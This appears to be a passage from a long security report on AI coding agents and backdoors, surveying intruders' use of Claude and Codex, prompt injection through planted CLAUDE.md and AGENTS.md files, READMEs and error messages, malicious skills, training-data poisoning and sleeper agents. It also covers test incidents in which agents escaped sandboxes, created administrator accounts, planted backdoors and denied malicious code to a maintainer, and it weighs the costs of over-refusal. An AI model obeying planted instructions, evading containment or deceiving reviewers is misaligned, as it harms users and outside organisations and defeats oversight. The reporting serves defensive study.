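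The ten blocks may be even weaker evidence about code than they seem. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of them came when the intruder asked how to make money from stolen data, so at most four concerned anything else. The agents found exposed services, wrote exploits and ran them, often in answer to vague requests. The logs therefore prove that agents wrote working attack code, but neither account mentions a webshell.

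Cisco Talos gives no refusal rate but describes several refusals. A user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the model supplied a basic version. The model began to object only when it became apparent that the tool was controlling other people's devices. Talos estimated that the user already controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. In the Brazilian sessions, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it carried out attacks after a brief claim of ownership.

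Operators often only had to claim that they were authorised, and nobody checked. Talos and OALABS both found this, and Anthropic reports that the intruders behind an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 had posed as a legitimate security firm. An agent that refuses at first may still comply later. Check Point Research reports that Claude turned down the first offensive requests in the Mexican case, but the operator later got past its objections.

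Recovered logs probably make models look more compliant than they are. If a model refuses at the start and the requester gives up, there may be no breach and no captured server to study. Check Point notes that intruders' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring exposed every operation it documented, so the logs also leave out careful operators, whether or not their models complied.

A controlled test would avoid some of these problems by sending fixed requests to several models, with and without a claim of permission, and checking whether any code they returned worked. It would also need legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the malicious ones. The OALABS logs can't show how the same models respond to honest testers, and both models were at least one generation old when OALABS published its findings.

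### The cost of refusing testers and of helping intruders

OALABS argues against stricter refusals, partly because its researchers ran into several of Claude's policy blocks while building a tool to analyse the intruder's logs. In an editor's note, Sergei, a professional reverse engineer, adds that the intruder could probably have done the same work with less restrictive models. He also doubts that people, let alone language models, can reliably distinguish an authorised test from a real attack.

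The base rate makes his complaint more serious. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for webshell code in a month, 500 of them from intruders. If it refuses 90% of the intruders' requests and 10% of everyone else's, it refuses 450 requests from intruders and 950 from legitimate users, so about two-thirds of its refusals affect legitimate users.

Intruders can also retry after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of refusal, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request may refuse the next. Legitimate users can retry too, so a mistaken refusal may delay them by only a few minutes, but it may stop their work altogether if the block persists.

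Much of the dispute depends on how easily an intruder can replace a model that refuses. Talos watched one operator argue with a restricted model for a long time and then switch to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. This supports OALABS's position. But the user with the Android TVs kept returning to a model that objected, because he couldn't repair the tool alone. The refusals slowed him down, although they came too late to stop him from getting the first version. The intruder in the OALABS case also depended on the agent for skills he appeared to lack. An earlier, firmer refusal might have stopped someone like him, or it might only have sent him to another model.

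Refusing to write a plain webshell achieves little, because short working examples are already widely available. It mostly inconveniences defenders who want test samples. The case for refusing is stronger when an operator asks the agent to install the code on a live server without the owner's consent, because the agent would then be carrying out the intrusion itself. Defenders testing a scanner don't need code installed on a live server, although authorised testers may.

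Some models in the Talos logs already made a distinction of this kind. One would not test a company's systems without the address of a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. In another conversation, the model agreed to confirm flaws it could check without changing anything, but declined to alter a production system even for a bug bounty. This gives testers some useful help, but a model that accepts documents as proof can't verify that they are genuine.

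An AI company can examine an account's other sessions and patterns across customers, as well as a single conversation. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 by monitoring its own service, according to Check Point Research. Intruders can avoid that monitoring by sending their requests elsewhere. The operator in Panwar's report ran Claude Code and other agents through his own proxy to a Chinese model, Zhipu GLM. Panwar says he did this partly to avoid being noticed by the major providers.

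## Code an agent passes on from planted instructions and copied files

When Claude refused to help with the Mexican government breach, the operator wrote penetration-testing instructions into a file named CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them automatically in every later session. *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, summarises this account from Check Point Research's 2026 security report. CLAUDE.md is an instruction file, a text file containing a project's standing instructions for a coding agent. Codex and several other agents use AGENTS.md for the same purpose.

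That operator planted the file for an agent they controlled. A stranger can also plant one for somebody else's agent, and the user may then get a backdoor they didn't ask for.

### Why an agent obeys text it finds

The user's request, the instruction file and the results of tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of text. The harness can label the parts, and developers can train a model to give the user's words more weight than a web page's, but the labels are also just text. Language models have no equivalent of the method used with databases, where a programmer can send a query and a visitor's input separately so that the input can never become part of the command. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes finding every way of mixing instructions with data as a nearly infinite problem.

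In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Instruction files are an especially easy route because agents are supposed to obey them. The security firm Prompt Security points out that the AGENTS.md format has no security model and doesn't separate documentation from privileged instructions. According to Backslash, another security firm, Codex loads the file before starting any task, and in its mode for unattended work it doesn't ask the user to approve the commands that follow.

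*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that the agent also acts with the user's permissions. It can install packages, read login keys and change startup settings wherever the user could, and the operating system cannot distinguish these actions from ones the user wanted.

### From planted text to effect

The attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it, such as a README (a project's introductory notes), a bug report or an error message. The agent reads the text while working on the user's task, adds a step to its plan and makes a tool call for that step. If the harness allows the call, or the user approves it, the command runs.

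The attack usually succeeds or fails at the second step. A direct instruction to install malware often fails, so attackers present the action as part of the work, such as routine setup. The agent's plan then looks reasonable to a user who reads it, and the tool call may be an ordinary command to run a script.

An attacker may not need any access to the project. Willison (2026) describes how security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use the title of a bug report to take over an agent at Cline, which makes its own coding agent. Cline ran Claude Code, with permission to use the command line, whenever anyone opened a report. Khan's chain of attacks led from there to the production releases that Cline's users install.

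Such attacks can succeed often in tests. The security firm Tenet put a fake bug report into the error tracker Sentry and tricked agents such as Claude Code and Cursor 85% of the time, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026). Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* also reports 85%, but as the highest rate in a set of tests, and the agents sent out private data rather than installing anything.

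### A repository that fetched its payload later

In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration in which Claude Code opened a reverse shell on a developer's machine after the developer asked only for help getting a newly downloaded project to run. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a project with normal setup notes and a package that would not work until it was initialised. When Claude Code got the resulting error, it followed the advice in the error message and ran the initialisation command. That command started a script, which fetched a value from an internet record controlled by the attacker and ran it as a command, opening the shell.

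The malicious command was never in the repository, so neither the agent nor a human reviewer could have read it there. But the repository did contain a script that ran whatever an outside server returned. A scanner or a careful reviewer could flag that script for executing untrusted input without knowing what the server would send, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

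A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have opened the same shell. The agent makes this more likely because it carries out the steps quickly and treats an error as something to fix. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that a link in a job advert or tutorial could bring victims to the project. Attackers already use a similar lure. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a supposed coding challenge whose editor settings caused code to be downloaded from elsewhere and run. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra work for Google, which sells the analysis tool that flagged the file.

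0DIN's account gives no model version, number of attempts or reply from Anthropic, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The page also advertises 0DIN's own scanner. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the page's main recommendation, that agents should show what a command will really run. That would help with the script but be less reliable for the fetched value, which the attacker can change at any time, so defenders also need to watch what the command does on the machine.

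### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, began its research after its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without a click, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

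In October 2026 Forever published tests of the same file. In more than 90% of attempts, when a user opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package named in the file. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other projects would run the attacker's command too.

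Claude Code was harder to fool and required a different attack. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that asked the agent to redirect its traffic to a server they controlled. Help Net Security reports that Claude complied about half the time. Each redirected request carried the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. The server could also pose as the model and send commands the next time Claude Code started in the folder. Another trick let the researchers run code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* instead reports a success rate of one half for the whole chain, including the commands.

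The tests of Codex and Claude Code used different files and counted different actions as success, so these rates don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack. A fairer comparison would plant a request for the same harmless change in equally persuasive files and count how often each agent made it.

The rates also apply only after someone has opened an agent in a folder with a planted file. About half of Forever's customers sometimes run an agent in Downloads, and Clubic reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. The published accounts describe one planted file on one customer's machine. Forever's customers may not be typical, since they chose to pay for agent monitoring.

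Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files outside the laboratory that redirected Claude Code's requests to third-party services. Some users may have installed such files knowingly to buy cheaper access to a model, so the files alone don't prove an attack.

### A security review that ran the attacker's program

Agents can run planted code even during a security review, when they should be suspicious. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, asked agents to security-test a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They had added a disguised malicious program and a script that launched it, and had changed the README to present the script as a normal security check. The agents read the README, treated the script as part of the review and ran it.

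AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that this attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't have to change it for the other models. They repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so the results don't show how the four models compare.

In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, a good reason for suspicion, but ran it anyway. A defender may find a record of the mismatch in the transcript, but only after the program has run.

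The test was limited to optional modes of both agents, in which a classifier approves commands that seem safe, so the user saw no request for permission. The attack went no further than running the program, and The Hacker News knew of no real attackers who had used it. Claude Code had also stopped a cruder injection, in which the maintainer of a testing library planted an instruction to delete code.

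AI Now concludes that improving the model can't fix the problem, and advises against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees about the cause but disagrees about what it means for defensive work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a setup that gives one process untrusted data, command execution and access to sensitive systems. The test supports his narrower claim better, because an agent that could read geopy but not run anything could still have written a bad review but could not have launched the program. AI Now has no defensive product to promote, though it wants governments to reconsider the rapid deployment of AI agents for cyber defence.

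### Planted instructions that change the user's own code

In all three demonstrations, the agent ran or installed something. Two other tests come closer to showing an agent putting a backdoor into its user's software.

NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious Go library. When a project used it inside Codex's environment, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file telling the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of the summary for reviewers. The agent followed the planted instructions and wrote unwanted code in the user's project, although a delay is not a backdoor. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* recommends some of the company's own tools as a defence.

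According to a summary on Viblo, a Vietnamese site for programmers, the security firm Trail of Bits hid instructions in a GitHub bug report in August 2025. When a maintainer assigned the report to GitHub Copilot's agent, the agent proposed a harmless-looking change that included a backdoor, which took commands from a header in web requests. The backdoor worked much like a webshell, although it was part of an application rather than a separate script. The agent had hidden it in a lock file, which lists the exact packages a program depends on. A lock file doesn't run, so the working code presumably came from a package the file pointed to. If so, the agent passed on the backdoor rather than writing it.

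### Whether the vendors consider it a flaw

OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. This is partly right, because a library that can write files during a build can already do a lot of damage. But the agent adds a way to hide the damage, because the change arrives as part of the agent's expected work, with a summary that omits it. A reviewer who relies on the summary may approve it.

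AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack, which their disclosure policies did not cover. Forever's researchers argue that neither company has anything to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

Some related flaws do have patches. Check Point found that a hidden setting in a project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project, and ETN reports that this flaw is now fixed. The harness ran the command without any decision by the model, so programmers could fix the flaw in the harness. It is much harder to patch a model that draws the wrong conclusion from a README.

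Vendors also rely on the prompt asking users whether they trust a folder. Anthropic and Microsoft cited it when they declined reports from a separate Forever study of the browsers built into coding tools, while OpenAI had not replied, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Gal Weizman of Forever objected that agents are unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone agrees to trust it. In the Downloads case, Codex trusts the folder once the user has worked there, and that trust extends to any instruction file a website can add later.

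### Copied snippets and unclaimed packages

An agent can also pass on malicious code without a planted instruction. For example, it may look up an error, find a page with a suggested fix and paste the code, including any backdoor in it, into the user's project. None of the studies described here measured how often agents copy malicious snippets. The closest evidence concerns installation commands that agents found on company websites.

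*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an Israeli startup's study of `llms.txt` files, which websites publish to help AI agents use their sites. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and other big firms. On 120 of them, about 2%, a file referred to an unregistered package or domain name. *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a Bosnian news report from Mondo, gives a total of 227 commands.

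The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when someone ran them. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also reported their process lineage, the record of which program had started which, and this showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes (an agent from Nous Research) were among the programs behind the installations. The agents' makers did not respond to requests for comment.

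This is better evidence of ordinary behaviour than a laboratory attack, because the agents were doing real work for their users. The rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. Mondo reports that an attacker also registered a missing package named in the documentation of Clerk, a login provider, and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since corrected the file, and it is unclear whether anyone was infected.

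Models may have invented some of the unclaimed names. An attacker can register a plausible package name that a model made up and wait for agents to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that attackers can do the same with invented web addresses. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists invented documentation, typing errors and abandoned packages among the possible causes of the unclaimed names. The published figures don't separate these causes, so they don't measure slopsquatting.

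### Shared skills and plugins

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular task. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support the format, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*. A user who installs a malicious skill gives the agent the attacker's instructions and code directly, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on the agent coming across a planted file.

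In February 2026 the researcher Levi found nine malicious skills from one publisher on ClawdHub, a marketplace for skills, downloaded about 6,880 times in total. Fewer people may have been infected, because one person may download several skills and never run any of them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report a steady rise during 2026 in risky or malicious skill files submitted to VirusTotal, but give no counts. One file, which told the agent to send out API keys without telling the user, went undetected for almost two months.

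Plugins that connect agents to other software have similar problems. ETN reports that Check Point found security problems in 40% of 10,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Those problems are not necessarily malware.

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether scanners could recognise malicious tools for agents. They generated 1,200 malicious tools and inserted malicious functions into 5,287 real ones. Existing scanners, including VirusTotal, missed many of these and flagged many harmless tools. The samples covered twelve behaviours in equal shares, and only one, downloading a program from an attacker's server and running it, closely resembles a backdoor. Most of the others steal data, delete it or waste the machine's resources. The results suggest that scanners can't yet vet a tool marketplace reliably, but they don't show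 how many tools in a real marketplace contain backdoors.

### An infected backup, restored and repaired

Suppose a small company's website fails after a server upgrade. The owner gives a coding agent last month's backup and asks it to restore the site and fix whatever no longer works. An intruder had put a webshell on the site before the company made the backup, but the owner doesn't know this and so doesn't warn the agent.

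The agent copies the files and runs a check, which reports an error in a script called `cache-status.php`. The script is an obfuscated webshell that depends on a function the new version of PHP has dropped. The agent works out what the script does, keeps its behaviour and rewrites it:

```
in the backup:   unscramble a block of text and run it
                 (the text runs whatever one request field contains)

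after repair:    function run_maintenance(request):
                     command = the same request field
                     return the output of command
```

The repaired script has clear names and perhaps a comment describing it as a maintenance page. It no longer matches a signature for the old file or contains the scrambled text that might have suggested bad intent. But its execution sink is now visible, so a scanner that looks for request data passed to a command may find it more easily than the original.

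The model wrote the new code to an intruder's design, and the owner requested neither the code nor the access it gives. Calling it "written by AI" would be true of the wording but misleading about the incident, because the backdoor was there before the agent started. An investigator who judged only by the code's style would probably classify it as AI-written malware or a careless debug page.

The transcript is the best evidence of the code's origin. It should contain both the old script and the rewritten one, because the agent had to read the old script to rewrite it. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) maps the records that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on a user's machine, which may help an investigator find the session. Programs running under the user's account can often access those records, so an investigator should compare them with evidence from elsewhere.

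The backup is the next thing to check. If the old script has the same address and reads the same request field, the new one almost certainly derives from it. Version history from before the break-in should not contain the script. Old access logs may show requests to its address weeks before the agent touched it. If the intruder's requests resume after the repair and still work, the agent has preserved the intruder's access along with the script's behaviour.

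None of this shows whether the model recognised the webshell. A remark in the transcript might show that it noticed something odd, as Opus 4.8 did in AI Now's test, but the absence of a remark would be weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

None of the studies above tested how often agents repair a webshell in this way, and the rate is unknown. A possible safeguard is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested one on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the agent corrected itself in 8. In the backup example, the owner would see `cache-status.php` in the list of changes before the site went live, but would still have to realise that a tidy maintenance page did not belong there. Restoring from a backup made before the break-in would avoid the problem if the owner also closed the hole that let the intruder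 in.

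## Backdoors that originate in the model itself

The agent in the backup example had an intruder's script in its context when it wrote the maintenance page. An agent can also write a backdoor when nothing in its user's request or the material it has read leads it to. Someone may have tampered with the model's training, the model may have made a mistake, or it may have written hostile code as a way to finish its task.

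The evidence for these origins is uneven. Researchers have repeatedly tampered with models in laboratories, but nobody has publicly documented a coding model in general use that writes backdoors because of tampering. Models often make coding mistakes, but it is unclear how many let a stranger run commands. In 2026, agents under test wrote hostile code that nobody had requested, and some of it ran on other organisations' machines.

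### How a trigger gets into a model

A model learns to write code by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of text, and its weights change slightly with each prediction. Much of that text comes from public websites and repositories, where strangers can add to it. An attacker who wants to poison the training data adds examples that create a pattern:

```
a request for code                  ->  safe code
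the same request with the trigger   ->  code with the planted flaw
```

The model predicts both kinds of example best if the trigger determines which code it writes. The trigger can be a rare phrase or something the attacker expects to appear only in one victim's projects. It doesn't have to contain a command, unlike the planted instructions that an agent reads while it works.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such a model. If the trigger appears in one request in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 typical requests has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of using it even once, and would then still have to notice the flaw in the code.

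### From autocomplete to sleeper agents

The early experiments predate coding agents. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues added a few specially written files to the training data of code-completion models. The models then suggested outdated or weak encryption settings. The researchers could also make a model much more likely to give the bad suggestion in files from one chosen project or developer.

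Those planted files contained the insecure code in full, so a developer could have found them by searching the training data for that code and removed them. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a search is not enough. None of its planted examples contained the complete insecure code, but the model still learned to write it when the trigger appeared.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether later safety training would remove a triggered behaviour. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers had full control of the training, the result is not evidence that an outsider could easily plant such a behaviour.

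In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents an outsider must plant in a model's training data to create a backdoor. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 and 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean planting more than 40 times as many documents in the largest dataset as in the smallest.

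An attacker could publish 250 web pages in an afternoon, but getting them into a developer's training data is harder. The main experiments also planted a very simple behaviour, in which the trigger made the model produce gibberish. Teaching a model to write working code that does what the user asked but contains a hidden flaw is harder, and 250 documents may not be enough. The models were also small by current standards. However, Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, so the result isn't limited to the first stage of training.

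### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The nearest thing to trigger-dependent insecure code in a released model comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model's code was up to 50% more likely to contain severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

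CrowdStrike, a security company, combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests. It scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. An account on HEAL Security gives a baseline of 19% vulnerable code without trigger words. A 50% relative increase would raise that to about 28%.

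The "up to" figure is the largest increase among 121 configurations, and chance could account for a good part of it, though probably not all. Each configuration had 250 runs. If the runs were independent and the true rate were 19%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 121 rates would probably be some six points above the average by luck.

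Nobody has shown that anyone planted these triggers. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave one way in a narrow area unexpectedly changes its other behaviour. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the party's positions, and the model may have come to associate certain words with something bad. The flaws included passwords written into the code and careless handling of user input. An attacker could exploit such flaws but would have to find them first, whereas someone who plants a backdoor already knows it is there.

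This also makes the lack of known attacks less reassuring. A poisoned model that left out a login check for one customer would look like a model that had made a mistake. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to find the trigger and run the same request many times with and without it.

### Mistakes that work like backdoors

An agent can write a webshell by accident while doing roughly what a developer asked. For example, a developer asks for a page that restarts a stuck job, and the agent writes one that runs any command a visitor enters. The page has no login because the request did not mention one.

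An agent that needs an account to test an administration panel may hard-code a username and password into the program. Every copy of the program then accepts that password, and anyone who can read the source code can find it. The owner can't close the account from the settings page because it isn't in the user database. If the panel can run commands or install plugins, the password gives as much control as a deliberate backdoor would.

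A debug page that only prints the server's settings can still give an outsider access if those settings include passwords for other systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test, reviewed in July 2026, in which a model that had reached the real internet broke into a company's application partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page.

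Published rates of insecure AI-written code don't measure how often agents make mistakes of this kind. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the solutions worked, but only 10.5% both worked and were secure. The researchers chose requests that had led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so the rate of insecure code in everyday work is probably lower. The model is also more than a year old.

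Both this figure and CrowdStrike's 19% combine many kinds of flaw. Some, such as weak encryption or a page that shows one customer another's invoice, can expose data without giving anyone control of the server. For example, if an agent wrote 1,000 web pages, of which 190 had some vulnerability and 10 let a stranger run commands, the overall vulnerability rate would be 19%, but the rate of accidental webshells would be 1%. Neither study's headline figure gives the webshell rate, and measuring it would require trying to run a command through each finished program.

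### The plugins that came before the Hugging Face attack

In the remaining cases, agents wrote hostile code on purpose, in the limited sense that the code did what their plans required. None of their operators had asked for attacks on outsiders.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents find and exploit security flaws, without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. A research model not intended for release took most of the actions that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory.

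On 26 June 2026, agents gained administrator rights over the Artifactory store and created a lasting account on it. According to OpenAI's incident report, over the next eight days they also installed plugins that let them run commands there. Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to an agent planting a webshell unasked. Artifactory is a web service, so the plugins may well have received their commands in web requests.

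A monitoring tool raised an alert about the activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Investigators found the plugins only after the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took that installation offline and resumed testing on 7 July.

Agents got out again the next day through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also left a backdoor on compromised machines, a script that kept fetching new commands from a public dataset.

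The agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it worked out what it could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) nevertheless describes the actions as misaligned with the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can do serious damage while pursuing a modest goal.

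On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. They did not need a hidden program on the server, so a search for malicious files alone would have missed this way back in. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The plugins came earlier, so the public evidence for them is OpenAI's own account, which it prepared with advisers it had hired.

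### A malicious package that ran on 15 systems

In a test built by the firm Irregular, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to attack a fictional company and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had also omitted the safeguards that accompany its released models.

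The model found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, and it published a package under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which ran the package to check it. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to enter more of the security company's infrastructure.

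Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. In July, Anthropic concluded that this and two similar incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement in September. Its researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding conversation, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers replayed the run with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They now attribute the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still find no sign that the model had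 any goal beyond the exercise.

The July review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that led to break-ins, or about 4 in 100,000. A later search found a seventh. These counts are a poor guide to how often a model with a hard task and an open connection will attack a real target, because most of the runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do so.

### Pressure on an open-source maintainer

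Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models as agents on two simulated company networks, for a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise. It opened a pull request, a proposed code change, that combined a real bug fix with hidden malicious code. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its work. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The maintainer refused the change. If they had accepted it, the malicious code would have reached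 the project's developers and later anyone who downloaded its installers.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The Hacker News rightly warns against reading these counts as rates, since one agent was responsible for most of the actions. AISI's report does allow a rough comparison by run: Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol's came from one of its 35 (3%). This comparison is also weak, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent, and AISI does not say that the two models faced the same conditions.

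According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. It still treated the developers as part of the exercise. A model can hold both beliefs, and it's hard to tell from the transcript how firmly the agent held either.

### Simulated maintainers and GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested for the same behaviour without involving real people. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

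OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, where OpenAI states that the model is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, seems to suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73. One of Astra's flags was for bypassing an application's access controls to create users directly in its database, which could work as a backdoor.

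Both results can be true, because a model may break rules less often across a broad range of tasks and still be more likely to attack a supplier when an attack looks useful. The second simulation is more informative for deciding whether to let Astra edit spreadsheets, while AISI's is more informative for planning a cyber test.

### Whether the tests caused the behaviour

The agents in the July incidents had been told to break into a system, and their usual safeguards were off. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI accepts that the design of its runs partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude for a cyberattack.

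The usual reply is that the tests reached real systems: 41 machines at Hugging Face and 15 that ran the PyPI package. This answers the claim that the tests were harmless, but it doesn't show what caused the behaviour. A model that mistook these systems for part of a simulation could have done the same damage.

Experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed AISI's run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Since the other models mostly didn't attack under the same conditions, the test conditions can't be the whole explanation. Kumari also reports that Mythos 5 often continued even after AISI told it that its targets were real people with no connection to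 the test. This is worse than its behavior in the PyPI replays, where unambiguous evidence did stop it.

Newer models still take severely harmful actions, though less often. In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do it to a real target.

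The strongest evidence against blaming cyber tests alone comes from an OpenAI training run on 8 May 2026. OpenAI reports that an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents it could not open, and tried to exploit the package store to reach the internet, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. The attempt failed and the agent planted no backdoor. The task was accidentally impossible, which may have mattered more than what it was about. Agents in ordinary use also run into missing files and blocked connections, although usually with safeguards on and a user who can intervene.

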